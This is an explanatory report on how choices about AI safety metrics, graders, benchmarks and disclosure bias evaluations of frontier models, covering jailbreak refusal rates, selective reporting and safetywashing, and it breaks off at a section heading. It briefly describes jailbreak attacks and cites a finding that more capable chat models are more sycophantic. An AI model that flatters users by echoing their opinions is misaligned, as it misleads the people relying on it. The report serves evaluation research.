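# Who chooses AI safety metrics, and how the choice biases evaluations of frontier models

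## What a safety metric is and who chooses it

An AI safety metric is a rule that turns an AI system's observed behaviour into a number describing how often, or how badly, the system acts in ways that could cause harm. One common rule takes a list of harmful requests and calculates the share that a model refuses. Developers, academic researchers and governments use these numbers to compare models, decide whether a model is ready for release and inform the public about its risks. The numbers matter most for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time.

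An evaluation is any structured test of a model. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks or prompts together with a metric, so that different people can run the same test on different models. Developers usually release a model with a system card (some companies say model card), which reports the model's tests and safeguards. Testing by the developer is first-party evaluation, and testing by anyone else is third-party evaluation. Developers do much of the testing themselves. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the models Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, the company ran most of the evaluations in-house and used outside evaluators for others.

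The European Union's AI Act also gives benchmarks a role in deciding which general-purpose models pose systemic risks (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, 2025). *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?*, the paper that describes this role, reviews about 100 critical studies and supports the view that no benchmark is neutral, because whoever designs one makes value judgments as well as technical choices.

### The decisions behind one number

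OpenAI reports that its model Astra refuses 91.5% of requests on the company's own set of cyber jailbreak evaluations, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. A jailbreak is an input designed to get past a model's safeguards. Like nearly every safety number, the 91.5% depends both on the model and on decisions people made before and after the test.

| Decision | What it settles | Who usually makes it |
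|---|---|---|
| Harm | Which misuse or failure counts | The developer, through its usage policy; regulators for some severe risks |
| Prompts | Which requests stand in for that harm | The author of a public benchmark; the developer or an outside evaluator for a private test |
| Attempts | How many tries each request gets | Whoever runs the test |
| Grading | Who or what judges the answers | The benchmark author, though testers sometimes substitute another grader |
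| Averaging | How single verdicts become one figure | The benchmark author or the developer |
| Threshold | Which score requires action, such as added safeguards or no release | The developer; in some cases a regulator |
| Publication | Whether outsiders see the result | Whoever ran the test, most often the developer |

*The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) observes that the people who run a benchmark are usually not the people who built it. Testers therefore inherit choices they do not control.

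A safety score covers only the harms chosen for testing. Astra's 91.5% concerns cyber misuse and doesn't measure the safety of medical advice, for example. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 81% test only risks that their creators had defined in advance. A failure that nobody anticipated cannot lower a score on these benchmarks.

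OpenAI draws some of its harder test prompts from production, meaning real use of its products, and from red-teaming, in which people deliberately try to make a model misbehave. These prompts are realistic, but outsiders cannot easily build the same test because they have no access to the company's production traffic. Outsiders can inspect public prompt sets, and they sometimes find flaws. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) examined a public set of 160 supposedly harmful prompts, ten of which were about political activities. They judged that answering one of the ten would clearly violate OpenAI's policy and that seven were borderline. The other two were clearly acceptable, so a model that answers them loses marks for harmless behaviour.

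The tester also has to pick a version of the model. Fable 5.1 is the same model as Mythos 5.1 but with stricter safeguards, and Anthropic decides which to evaluate for each test and notes its choice. Testing Mythos 5.1 shows what the model is capable of, while testing Fable 5.1 comes closer to what ordinary users meet.

An average safety score can hide differences in how severe harms are and how often they occur. Yu and colleagues found that 79% of the 210 benchmarks they reviewed reduce safety to a pass or fail rate, in which an insult and a usable weapon design may count the same. Only 36 distinguish levels of severity, and 14 of those give a principled reason for the levels. On one benchmark, the older model Claude 3 Haiku refused 97.8% of self-harm requests and 95.1% of hateful ones, which looks like nearly equal performance. Yu and colleagues multiplied the share of each kind of request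 that the model did not refuse by how often that kind occurs in a collection of real chatbot conversations, and estimated roughly 1 harmful exchange per 100,000 queries for self-harm and 7 for hate.

### When 1% and 63% are both true

Suppose that a model gives a harmful answer in 1% of attempts and that the attempts are independent. The probability of at least one harmful answer in 100 attempts is then 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. A developer that reports 1% and an outside evaluator that reports 63% would both be correct. The 1% figure may be the useful one for rude remarks, but the 63% figure is closer to the danger from a persistent user who wants weapons instructions, since one success can be enough.

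The calculation multiplies 0.99 by itself a hundred times, which assumes that attempts are independent and that each has the same 1% chance of producing a harmful answer. Independence means that the result of one attempt does not change the chances of the next. Real prompts differ in how often they fail. If 1% of prompts always produce a harmful answer and the other 99% never do, the average failure rate is still 1%, but the share of prompts that have failed at least once after 100 tries each is also only 1%. If half the prompts fail 2% of the time and the other half never fail, that share is about 43%. For plain repetition, 63% is therefore the upper limit. A user who learns from each refusal could exceed it, because later attempts would be more likely to succeed.

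Chouldechova and colleagues observed the effect of this spread in experiments with two of Meta's Llama 2 models and 100 harmful prompts. The average success rate for a single attempt stayed near 20% under most settings. The share of prompts that succeeded at least once in 49 attempts rose under some settings, because those settings gave a small chance of success to many prompts that previously had almost none.

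The same group asked when it is valid to compare two attack success rates, the shares of harmful goals that attackers achieve against a model. They concluded that both rates must estimate quantities that it makes sense to compare, and that both must measure those quantities accurately. Published work often fails the first condition. In one study that they re-examined, researchers reported a success rate of 89% for their own attack method and 31% for a rival, but they had taken the best of 392 answers to each prompt for their own method and only a single answer for the rival. With 392 independent tries, even a 1% chance per try yields at least one success about 98% of the time. Chouldechova and colleagues liken this to a medical trial that compares two-year survival under a new treatment with three-year survival under the old one. The rival method may still have been worse, but we can't tell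 from these two rates.

### Poor choices and faulty tests

A safety score can mislead because someone carried out the test badly or because the metric was a poor choice. Chouldechova and colleagues call the first problem measurement error and the second a conceptual gap. To illustrate the gap, they imagine a tester who defines undesirable behaviour as any answer containing the word "hibiscus". A computer could apply this definition without a mistake, but the score would have nothing to do with safety.

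Grading supplies the clearest cases of error. Many tests use a second AI model as the grader, and graders make two kinds of mistake: they miss harmful answers and they flag safe ones. The expected score is

reported rate = (share of harmful answers caught × true rate) + (share of safe answers wrongly flagged × (1 − true rate)).

A grader that is right about 80% of the answers from each of two systems can still make one look considerably more dangerous than the other, even if both fail half the time. If the grader catches 76% of the first system's harmful answers and wrongly flags 16% of its safe ones, the reported failure rate is 46%. If it catches 90% and wrongly flags 30% for the second system, the reported rate is 60%. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a similar case from practice, in which researchers' graders often mistook a safe habit of Claude 2.1 for harmful behaviour but rarely made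 that mistake with other models.

Better graders and larger samples reduce error, but they don't fix a badly chosen metric, and an outside evaluator who repeats the test exactly will reproduce the misleading result. A developer can make a biased choice without bad faith, for example by picking the test that is cheapest to run or the one it ran last year.

### Construct validity

Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the property it is meant to measure. The Bias Benchmark for Question Answering (BBQ), a widely used test of social bias, shows how validity can fail. One item tells the model that Maria and John often go to the gym together and asks who is strong. The correct answer is that the text doesn't say. A model that answers "John" may hold a stereotype, or it may just reason badly. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53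 models on 56 benchmarks and found that BBQ accuracy tracks scores on reasoning tests more closely than scores on other tests of bias. General ability lifts scores on many tests at once, which makes it possible to present capability gains as safety gains, a practice called safetywashing. The study's method does not remove this influence, so BBQ may still measure some bias, but a rising score is weak evidence that bias has fallen.

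*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), by a team led by the University of Oxford, is the broadest survey of the problem. The team started with 46,114 articles from the proceedings of six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. A keyword search narrowed these to 2,189, and an AI model screened those down to 522. From these, 29 expert reviewers selected the 445 that introduced a new or substantially changed benchmark for language models. The reviewers coded each article on what its benchmark was meant to measure, the tasks, the scoring method and the evidence its authors gave for their claims.

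Almost every article had a weakness. About 78% defined the property they tested, but 47.8% of those definitions were contested, and alignment benchmarks often tried to measure disputed concepts such as "harmlessness". Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. Only 16.0% of the articles used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models, so readers of the rest cannot tell whether a difference is real or due to chance. Just over half (53.4%) gave any evidence that their benchmark was valid. In its announcement of the review, *Study identifies weaknesses in how AI systems are evaluated* (2025), the Oxford Internet Institute warned against the common assumption that a model has a doctor's expertise because it does well on multiple-choice medical questions.

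The review leaves out benchmarks that companies released without formal peer review, so it provides no evidence for or against private test sets like the one behind OpenAI's 91.5%. Agreement between reviewers was also only moderate, averaging 0.52 on the 46 articles that two people coded, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Still, separate work supports the finding on statistics. In *BetterBench* (2024), Reuel, Hardy and colleagues scored 24 benchmarks against 46 criteria and also found that most did not report statistical significance.

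### How a sound metric loses its value

A metric can be valid when it is published and become less informative later. One cause is saturation, which occurs when models score so near the maximum that a test no longer separates them. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) measured saturation in 60 benchmarks by comparing the gap between the best and fifth-best models' scores with the statistical noise in those scores. If those two models scored 95% and 93% on a test of 1,000 questions, the test's saturation would be 0.89 on the paper's scale from 0 to 1, which counts as high. The paper found high or very high saturation in 29 of the 60 benchmarks. The exact count is less certain than the ranking of the benchmarks. When the researchers changed how their formula accounts for test size, the ranking barely moved, but in one comparison only 18% of the benchmarks stayed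 in the same saturation band.

Saturation can be good news, because if every leading model passes a valid test, the models may have mastered the task. But it makes scores near a threshold hard to interpret. Anthropic tested how well a version of Mythos 5.1 without safeguards could run online influence campaigns, and the score fell in the range that the company associates with one of its thresholds for harmful manipulation. Anthropic classed the result as inconclusive because the test appeared saturated and used simulated people as targets. Both reasons are plausible, but Anthropic had chosen the test and the threshold, and it also decided what a score in that range meant.

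Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure tends to lose its value once people optimise for it. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) traces the idea to monetary policy, where Goodhart noticed that statistical regularities tended to collapse once policymakers used them for control. Refusal rates are an example in AI safety. Desai and colleagues found that models which refuse more harmful requests also tend to refuse more harmless ones. A developer that trained only for refusals could therefore raise its safety score with a model that refuses harmless questions from chemistry students. Reporting both how often a model answers harmful requests and how often it refuses harmless ones partly guards against this, and OpenAI does so for GPT-6 Astra.

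Path dependence means that an early choice persists because later work was built on it or compared with it. RealToxicityPrompts, a benchmark of hateful and toxic language, relies on an automated scorer called Perspective API. According to *The Benchmark Trap* (2026), the pair became the accepted standard for toxicity despite known flaws, and the scorer is now due to shut down. Keeping an old test can be reasonable because shared benchmarks make models comparable, as *Emergent evaluation hubs in a decentralizing large language model ecosystem* (2025) notes, and a developer that drops one can no longer use it to compare new models with its earlier ones. *Deprecating Benchmarks* (2025) argues that developers also have little incentive to retire tests on which their models do well.

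BBQ fits this pattern. Researchers had linked it to reasoning by 2023, but according to Desai and colleagues, it was the only bias benchmark that OpenAI reported for GPT-5 in August 2025 and that Anthropic reported for Claude Sonnet 4.6 in February 2026. Anthropic's September 2026 system card still has a section on it.

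## What developers report when they release a model

A developer that releases a model usually publishes an announcement (a blog post or press release for a general audience) and often a longer system card. The developer decides which results go into each. Two large studies have examined these decisions. One covers the benchmarks in announcements, nearly all of which test capability. The other compares what developers disclose about social harms and costs with what outside researchers publish on the same topics.

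### Benchmarks in announcements

Baack, Buschek and Bohacek (2026), in *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders*, recorded every benchmark that 11 developers named when they announced 139 models in 2025. They picked developers whose models did well on Chatbot Arena, a public site where people vote on models' answers, and appear among the notable models in Stanford's AI Index. The 11 include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and four Chinese developers. They read the announcements by hand and counted different sizes of the same model as one release. They found at least one benchmark in 112 of the 139 announcements, and 231 different benchmarks in all.

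Most of these benchmarks are little help in comparing models from different developers, because 146 of them (63.2%) were each used by only one developer. Of all the benchmarks, 89 (38.5%) appeared in just one release. Even the most common, the 2025 edition of the American mathematics competition AIME, appeared in only 46.8% of the announcements, and the fifteenth most common appeared in 16.0%.

Developers' use of their own benchmarks explains only a small part of the fragmentation. Baack and colleagues counted 36 benchmarks that a developer had wholly or partly created and then used on its own models. Even if no other developer used any of those 36, that would leave 110 benchmarks that only one developer used and had no part in creating. Differences between products probably explain some of the rest. The sample includes models that generate images, audio or video, and a developer of an image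 generator has no use for a coding test. The published percentages don't separate these cases from those where developers could have tested similar models on the same benchmark.

Developers also disagree about what a given benchmark measures. The LiveCodeBench paper describes the benchmark as a test of coding ability, yet only 53.7% of the announcements that used it presented it that way. DeepSeek, Mistral and Z.ai sometimes listed it under reasoning. xAI first filed it under coding and later under "cost-efficient intelligence", while Alibaba called it "text" in some releases. The label changes what the score is taken to show, and evidence that a test measures coding is not evidence that it measures reasoning in general. Western developers reported GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, more than any other benchmark. It was written for research on how people can supervise AI systems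 whose answers even experts struggle to check, a purpose few readers would guess from a launch post.

### Safety results and company-made tests

Baack and colleagues state that none of the 231 benchmarks addresses bias, potential harms or safety. As an example, they note that none covers prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in material the model reads. Their statement is slightly too strong, because their own classification includes a small health category, which they define as covering the accuracy and safety of answers to medical questions.

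The study covers only announcements and deliberately excludes model cards, where developers usually put their safety results, so it is not evidence that the 11 developers skipped safety testing. It does show that someone who reads only the announcement will learn a lot about what a model can do but almost nothing about its risks. To get the safety results, they have to find and read a much more technical document.

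Benchmark authors increasingly work for companies. Across all 231 benchmarks, 43.9% of authors had an industry affiliation and 39.0% an academic one. For benchmarks published in 2025, the shares were 49.3% and 33.0%. Among Western developers, the industry share was 52.3% overall and 64.5% for the 2025 benchmarks. Government employees made up less than 0.5% of authors in every group.

These figures come from one year of announcements, so they compare newer benchmarks with older ones that were still in use. They can't show the mix in earlier years such as 2022, and an older academic test still in use in 2025 may not be typical of its time. The figures also count authors, so a test with hundreds of contributors gets more weight than one with five.

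The evidence on developers' own tests supports the same conclusion. OpenAI alone reported results on 10 benchmarks it had created. Of the 36 self-made benchmarks in the data, 52.8% dated from 2025, compared with 28.1% of all the benchmarks. A developer that writes its own test knows what the test rewards long before its rivals do, and it can choose tasks that suit the model it is building. It may also be the first to have a model for which the test makes sense. *VERA-MH* (2026), which introduces a test of chatbots' responses in mental health conversations, notes that a new model may need a new test because it has saturated the old ones or gained abilities that nobody had tested before. It adds that a developer can also release a test alongside a model to advertise its lead, especially when the model tops the ranking because its makers had access to the test during training.

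### Humanity's Last Exam

Once several developers report a benchmark, others have a reason to report it too, since readers will look for the number. This is a source of path dependence, and Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) is an example. Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025) introduced it in January 2025. The organisers came from the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, and Scale AI, a data company. Nearly 1,000 experts contributed to its 2,500 questions, according to the University of Sydney (2026).

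In July 2025 the research laboratory FutureHouse reviewed the text-only chemistry and biology questions in HLE. According to Baack and colleagues, FutureHouse found that peer-reviewed literature directly contradicted the answers to 29% (±3.7 percentage points) of them. More than 60% of the mentions of HLE in the 2025 announcements came after this review.

The 60% figure is good evidence that the criticism did not stop developers from adopting HLE, but it doesn't show whether some would have used it more if the review had never appeared. July falls near the middle of the period between the benchmark's release and the end of 2025, so a benchmark of constant popularity would have received about half its mentions after the review anyway. New benchmarks also take time to catch on, which would raise that share.

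Developers could also have argued that the errors were too few to matter. Chemistry makes up 7% of the exam, and biology and medicine 11%. If the 29% rate held for all of these questions, including those with images, about 5% of the exam would have contradicted answers. That is too many for comparing two models whose scores differ by two points, though it is tolerable when they differ by 20.

Later work suggests that the problem is larger. For *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) had experts check every question and its answer. As an additional check, several AI models attempted each question eight times. The team accepted 668 of the 2,500 questions without changes, revised 1,143, and labelled the remaining 689 uncertain, in some cases because experts disagreed or the team lacked the right specialist. Eight leading models scored 7 to 10 percentage points higher on the revised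 exam than on the original, and 30 to 40 points higher on questions where the original wording or answer was wrong.

Part of the gain may come from the method. Zhai and colleagues used AI models to flag suspicious questions and suggest repairs. Human experts made the final decisions, but the suggestions could have pulled some corrected answers towards those that models tend to give. The whole team also works for Alibaba, one of the developers that report HLE scores. Still, 668 is low, and hard to attribute entirely to the method or the team's affiliation.

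The method for selecting questions may have contributed to the errors. Phan and colleagues rejected questions that leading models could already answer. This kept the exam hard, but it also let through questions with wrong official answers, because a model that answers one of these correctly is marked wrong. For example, if 50 of 1,000 submitted questions had wrong official answers and models solved 80% of the other 950, the filter would keep all 50 faulty questions but only 190 sound ones. About 21% of the remaining questions would then be faulty. Expert reviewers would have to catch them, and few people can check questions on topics as specialized as hummingbird tendons.

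Developers continued to use HLE in 2026. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) lists it among the harder tests that recent reports on frontier models favour over older ones. Researchers can unintentionally reinforce developers' choices. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (2026), which looks for faults in benchmarks, drew one group of tests from the headline tables of five developers' release reports, keeping those that at least two of the reports cited. This is a sensible use of limited effort, since errors in widely used tests do the most damage, but it also means that developers help determine which tests get outside scrutiny.

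HLE measures knowledge and reasoning, not safety. But developers have long reported BBQ results in system cards despite doubts about what the test measures, which suggests that safety tests can persist in a similar way.

### Reporting on social harms and costs

*Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) includes the system cards and technical reports that Baack and colleagues left out. It covers what developers published when they released 186 models, going back to 2018, and treats the documents for each model as one report. It also covers 248 later sources, 211 of them entirely from third parties. The other 37 contained results from developers, 20 of which had also tested other companies' models.

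The researchers scored each source on seven topics: bias, sensitive content such as hate speech, unequal performance for different groups of people, environmental costs, privacy, financial costs, and the working conditions of people who label data and moderate content. The scale runs from 0 to 3:

| Score | What the source contains |
|---|---|
| 0 | No evaluation of the topic |
| 1 | A vague mention, such as a statement that the developer checks for bias |
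| 2 | A concrete result, such as a score on a named benchmark, with little about the method |
| 3 | Enough detail to understand the test and put its result in context |

For environmental and financial costs, a source could score a 1 by giving technical details, such as chip type and training time, that would let a reader estimate the cost. Two people independently scored a sample of 390 items and agreed on 85.4% of them.

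First-party reports scored an average of 0.77, and third-party evaluations scored an average of 2.64. Reuel and colleagues then controlled for the developer, its country, the type of organisation, the year and whether the model was open. For six of the seven topics, the odds of a higher score were still about 9 to 100 times higher for third-party evaluations. The researchers could not make this comparison for the seventh topic, working conditions, because they found no third-party evaluations of it.

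These scores measure how much detail a source gives about testing, not how good the testing was. A developer can get a 3 for thoroughly describing a poor bias test, but gets a 0 for an excellent test if it keeps the results private.

How the researchers gathered their sources also widens the gap. They included developers' reports regardless of which topics they covered, and gave a 0 for every topic a report left out. They found third-party sources by searching for evaluations of the seven topics, so nearly all of those sources covered at least one. They also kept only peer-reviewed papers from the main literature search, and peer reviewers expect authors to explain their methods.

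A rough calculation suggests that release reports score lower than third-party evaluations mainly because developers often publish nothing on a topic, and less because they describe their tests badly. Of the 186 release reports, 125 contain no evaluation of bias. The average bias score is about 0.7 across all 186 reports but about 2.1 across the 61 that cover bias, which is much closer to the third-party average, though still below it. For sensitive content, the topic developers cover most often, the average is about 1.8 across the 93 reports that cover it. The topics most often left out were working conditions (missing from 92% of release reports) and privacy (83%).

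### Changes over time

Reuel and colleagues found that reporting on bias and environmental costs had declined. They give average scores by quarter, and some quarters include only a few models. The table below combines the quarters of 2022, 2023 and 2024 into yearly averages, weighted by the number of models, and keeps the three quarters of 2025 separate.

| Release period | Models | Bias | Environmental costs | All seven topics |
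|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 17 | 0.94 | 1.71 | 0.84 |
| 2023 | 38 | 0.87 | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| 2024 | 74 | 0.58 | 0.65 | 0.55 |
| 2025, first quarter | 14 | 0.57 | 0.21 | 0.46 |
| 2025, second quarter | 22 | 0.32 | 0.27 | 0.28 |
| 2025, third quarter | 11 | 1.09 | 0.18 | 0.66 |

Environmental reporting fell most sharply between 2022 and 2023 and dropped again in 2025. Bias reporting fell more gradually until the middle of 2025, then recovered to 1.09 in the third quarter, above any yearly average. Reporting on sensitive content and privacy also improved that quarter, but environmental reporting did not. The quarter included 11 models, so a single report that moves from 0 to 3 raises the average by 0.27. The recovery could therefore reflect a few thorough reports and may not have lasted.

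A change in who releases models could produce a decline even if no developer changed its habits, so Reuel and colleagues also compared successive models from the same developer. Meta reported in detail on bias and harm for OPT, the first LLaMA and Llama 2, but only vaguely for its most recent release in the study. The researchers saw similar trends at Google and Anthropic, so new entrants are unlikely to explain the whole decline.

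Developers publish some information after release. Reuel and colleagues found that these later reports tended to be more complete than those at launch, although they had few to examine. OpenAI, for example, published fairness results for GPT-3.5 a year and a half after releasing the model. By then, many customers had already chosen a model and built products on it.

### Why developers leave topics out

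To learn the reasons, the same team interviewed ten people in the autumn of 2025. Five worked at for-profit companies, two at non-profit developers, two at universities and one at a civil society organisation. The team recruited them through its own contacts and showed them charts of the reporting trends before asking for explanations. The interviews are therefore useful for identifying possible reasons, but not for estimating how common each one is.

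In several accounts, companies put business first when deciding which evaluations to run. One company employee said that evaluations often run only if they "support product adoption, directly affect business metrics, or if regulation forces us". Another said that companies also test to understand their own risks and decide how much risk to accept. Testing for that purpose gives a company no particular reason to publish the results.

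Concern for reputation influences which topics developers report on. Developers covered sensitive content most consistently, and one university researcher explained that companies worry about being embarrassed by toxic output, which corporate risk management already addresses. The researcher thought bias and unequal performance were less connected to reputation. Concern for reputation can also discourage disclosure. An employee at one company called the environment "a touchy subject" and said that firms leave it out to avoid looking bad.

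The employee who spoke about product adoption also said that bias gets reasonable attention inside the company but is not a priority, and that "given the current political climate" it is "something we downplay". If this is common, developers could publish fewer bias results without testing any less. The study cannot distinguish this from a real drop in testing.

Other interviewees pointed to practical obstacles. Some said that good tests don't exist for most social impacts, or that bias depends too much on context for a general test. Designing new methods takes a long time, and one non-profit lacked the staff. Environmental estimates require knowing where a data centre is, and some providers of computing power won't tell their customers.

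Reuel and colleagues use the trends to separate these explanations. Developers used to publish detailed environmental figures, so they evidently know how to, and the decline looks more like a change in priorities. Reporting on privacy and working conditions was always sparse, which fits a lack of methods. The argument is convincing for environmental reporting but less so for working conditions, because a developer needs no new methods to report how many people label its data, in which countries and for what pay.

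### Which models outsiders test

Third-party evaluators fill some of the gaps, but they also choose what to evaluate. Just over half of the third-party results that Reuel and colleagues collected (1,388 of 2,719) concern sensitive content. Part of this imbalance may come from their search, which used broad words such as "harm" and "culture" for that topic. They found no third-party results on working conditions, which outsiders can hardly evaluate because only the developer has the information. Financial and environmental costs are also hard for outsiders to evaluate, though less so.

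Third-party evaluators also favour well-known models. Reuel and colleagues found 134 third-party evaluations of sensitive content for Alibaba's models, 127 for Google's and 101 for Anthropic's, but one each for Ant Group in China and G42 in the United Arab Emirates. American models received the most attention overall, followed by Chinese ones. The researchers acknowledge that their sample favours visible models, but they consider the pattern clear.

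Testing the most popular models first makes sense because their failures affect the most people. However, users of a less popular model may have no safety results to consult if its developer publishes none and outsiders don't test it. A lack of bad results for such a model is very weak evidence that it is safe.

### What selection alone can do

*GardenBench* (2026) points out that developers can report results on the benchmarks where their models do well and omit the rest.

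Suppose a new model is exactly as safe as the one it replaces. The developer compares them on 20 independent measures and publishes the five best results. The differences are only random noise, normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. On average, the five largest of 20 such values are about 1.87, 1.41, 1.13, 0.92 and 0.75. Their mean is about 1.2, so the new model seems to have improved by 1.2 standard deviations when it has not improved at all. If the noise on each measure has a standard deviation of 2 percentage points, the developer would report an average gain of about 2.4 points.

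A reader would not detect the selective reporting with ordinary statistics. The mean of five independent measures chosen in advance has a standard deviation of 1/√5, or about 0.45. A mean of 1.2 is 2.7 standard deviations above zero, and a mean at least that high would occur by chance about once in 300 times. A careful reader who didn't know about the other 15 measures would wrongly conclude from accurate published numbers that the improvement was real.

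Real measures are rarely independent, which weakens the effect. If every pair of measures has a correlation of ρ, the expected gain from picking the best five shrinks to about 1.2 × √(1 − ρ), or roughly 0.86 standard deviations at a correlation of 0.5. Larger test samples also weaken the effect, because they reduce the noise. But a developer that could choose from 100 independent measures would gain about 2.0 standard deviations by picking the best five.

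Neither study proves that developers pick results in this way. Baack and colleagues saw only the benchmarks that developers chose to announce. Reuel and colleagues scored how much detail developers gave and had no access to private results. Detecting this kind of selection would require a record of every test a developer ran.

The few cases with direct evidence all concern capability. *The Benchmark Trap* quotes Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, saying that the results for Llama 4 "were fudged a little bit" and that the team used different models for different benchmarks. That amounts to choosing the best of several models for each test. The paper also describes how OpenAI advertised its o3 model with a score on FrontierMath, a difficult mathematics benchmark whose creation it had funded. The funding stayed secret until the release, and OpenAI's promise not to train on the benchmark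 was only verbal. The OpenAI case concerns influence over a test rather than the choice of which results to publish, but in both cases readers lacked information they needed to judge the scores.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) compared nine benchmarks on which leading developers had reported results at least once with ten on which they had not. If developers optimised for the tests they report, or published only flattering scores, models should seem more capable on the first group, but the difference was not statistically significant. This is mildly reassuring, though 19 benchmarks are too few to rule out a modest effect. The comparison would also miss cases where a developer reports a benchmark for one model and drops it for the next.

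Developers also have innocent reasons to change what they report, such as needing new tests for new products. In Baack and colleagues' data, all 12 benchmarks of strategic planning dated from 2025, as did 7 of the 13 that test how models use software tools. Developers were then starting to sell models as agents that carry out long tasks, and older question-and-answer tests could not measure how well models did this.

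Saturation is another good reason to omit a score. OpenAI and Anthropic released GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5 without scores on MMLU, a general knowledge test on which several leading models had already passed 90%. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* warns against reading such a gap as a sign of poor performance, but notes that developers may also omit a test to save money or improve their market position. Indian models had their strongest results on MMLU and on MATH-500, a mathematics test also missing from the two releases, so they could no longer be compared directly with the two frontier models on those tests.

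Developers may withhold details about tests of the most dangerous capabilities for safety reasons. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) examined how developers describe tests of whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons, and found that the level of detail varied considerably between companies. The paper suggests that some companies may have left out sample questions because these could reveal sensitive information, and it recommends that they share the full details with an independent third party. But security concerns cannot explain every omission, because developers also left out basic facts such as the number of questions in a test, which they could often have copied from the benchmark's original paper.

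## Safety benchmarks that track general capability

A developer can also report progress on safety by choosing tests on which more capable models almost always score higher. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) compared models' scores on common safety benchmarks with their general capability, and found that scores on about half of the benchmarks rose closely with capability. Most of the team came from the Center for AI Safety, one of the organisations behind Humanity's Last Exam.

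### Turning capability into one number

The team collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 capability benchmarks covering knowledge, mathematics and common-sense reasoning, and put them in a table with one row per model and one column per benchmark. They then standardised each column by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation, so that benchmarks with widely spread scores would not dominate.

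The next step is principal component analysis. Imagine a chart with one benchmark on each axis and a point for every model. If models that do well on one benchmark usually do well on the other, the points form a long cloud running from the bottom left to the top right. The first principal component is the direction in which the cloud is longest, and a model's position along it is its capability score. With 12 benchmarks the cloud has 12 dimensions, but the idea is the same:

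capability score = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + w₁₂z₁₂

Here each z is a model's standardised score on one benchmark. The weights w, whose squares add up to 1, spread the models out as much as possible.

Finally, the team ranked the models by capability and by each safety benchmark, and calculated the Spearman correlation between the two rankings. The correlation is 1 if the rankings are identical, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and near 0 if they have no consistent relationship. The team scored every safety benchmark so that higher means safer.

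Here is an invented example with five models and two capability tests:

| Model | Knowledge | Maths | Capability score | Truthful answers | Jailbreaks resisted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 20 | −2.0 | 30 | 70 |
| B | 60 | 50 | 0.0 | 45 | 50 |
| C | 70 | 30 | −0.5 | 40 | 90 |
| D | 80 | 40 | 0.5 | 60 | 80 |
| E | 90 | 60 | 2.0 | 55 | 60 |

With two positively correlated tests, both weights are 1/√2, or about 0.71. Model B's standardised scores are −0.71 for knowledge and 0.71 for maths, so its capability score is 0. Model E's are both 1.41, so its capability score is 2.0. The two tests have a correlation of 0.7, so the capability score captures (1 + 0.7)/2, or 85%, of the variance in the table.

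The Spearman correlation is 1 − 6Σd²/(n(n² − 1)), where n is the number of models and d is the difference between a model's two ranks. The truthfulness ranking differs from the capability ranking only in the order of models D and E, so Σd² is 2 and the correlation is 0.9. For the jailbreak ranking, Σd² is 26 and the correlation is −0.3.

In the real data, the capability score captured 70.8% of the variance among the chat models and 78.3% among 27 base models, which lack the extra training that turns a model into a chat assistant. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found the same pattern in newer models. It applied a related method to 156 models and ten benchmarks, and a single factor accounted for 75% of the variance.

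### Which safety tests follow capability

Ren and colleagues treated correlations below 0.40 as low. For comparison, the capability benchmarks had an average correlation of about 0.68 with one another. These are some of the results for chat models:

| Benchmark | What a high score is meant to show | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | The model recognises right and wrong in everyday situations | 0.82 |
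| ANLI | It can handle language questions written to fool older models | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA, multiple choice | It avoids common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | It gives the kind of answers people prefer | 0.79 |
| BBQ, disambiguated | It avoids stereotypes when the text gives the answer | 0.77 |
| CrowS-Pairs | It does not favour stereotyped sentences | 0.29 |
| HarmBench, human-written jailbreaks | It resists jailbreaks | −0.31 |
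| BBQ, ambiguous | It avoids stereotypes when the text leaves the answer open | −0.37 |
| MACHIAVELLI | It avoids unethical acts in text-based games | −0.53 |
| Sycophancy | It does not repeat the user's opinion | −0.67 |
| WMDP, biology | It lacks knowledge useful for biological weapons | −0.88 |

Safety tests with similar labels can differ greatly in how closely they track general capability. ANLI and HarmBench, for example, both count as tests of robustness. ETHICS and MACHIAVELLI both concern morality, but ETHICS tests what a model knows and MACHIAVELLI tests what it does. The team suggests that tests of knowledge are more likely to track capability than tests of behaviour, but warns against assuming this of any test without measuring it.

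The more capable chat models were more sycophantic and, on WMDP, showed more knowledge that could help someone build a weapon. The WMDP result is nearly automatic, because the benchmark is a knowledge test on which correct answers lower the safety score.

Even within one benchmark, the correlation with general capability can depend on which questions count and how answers are scored. The BBQ item about Maria and John is ambiguous. In a disambiguated item the text supplies the answer, so the question is largely a reading test. BBQ includes these items for comparison, but according to Ren and colleagues, Google DeepMind has used them as a safety metric. On TruthfulQA, the correlation was 0.33 when models wrote their own answers and were scored only for truth. It was 0.73 when answers also had to be informative, so that "I have no comment" no longer earned full marks.

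### How a better model becomes a safety claim

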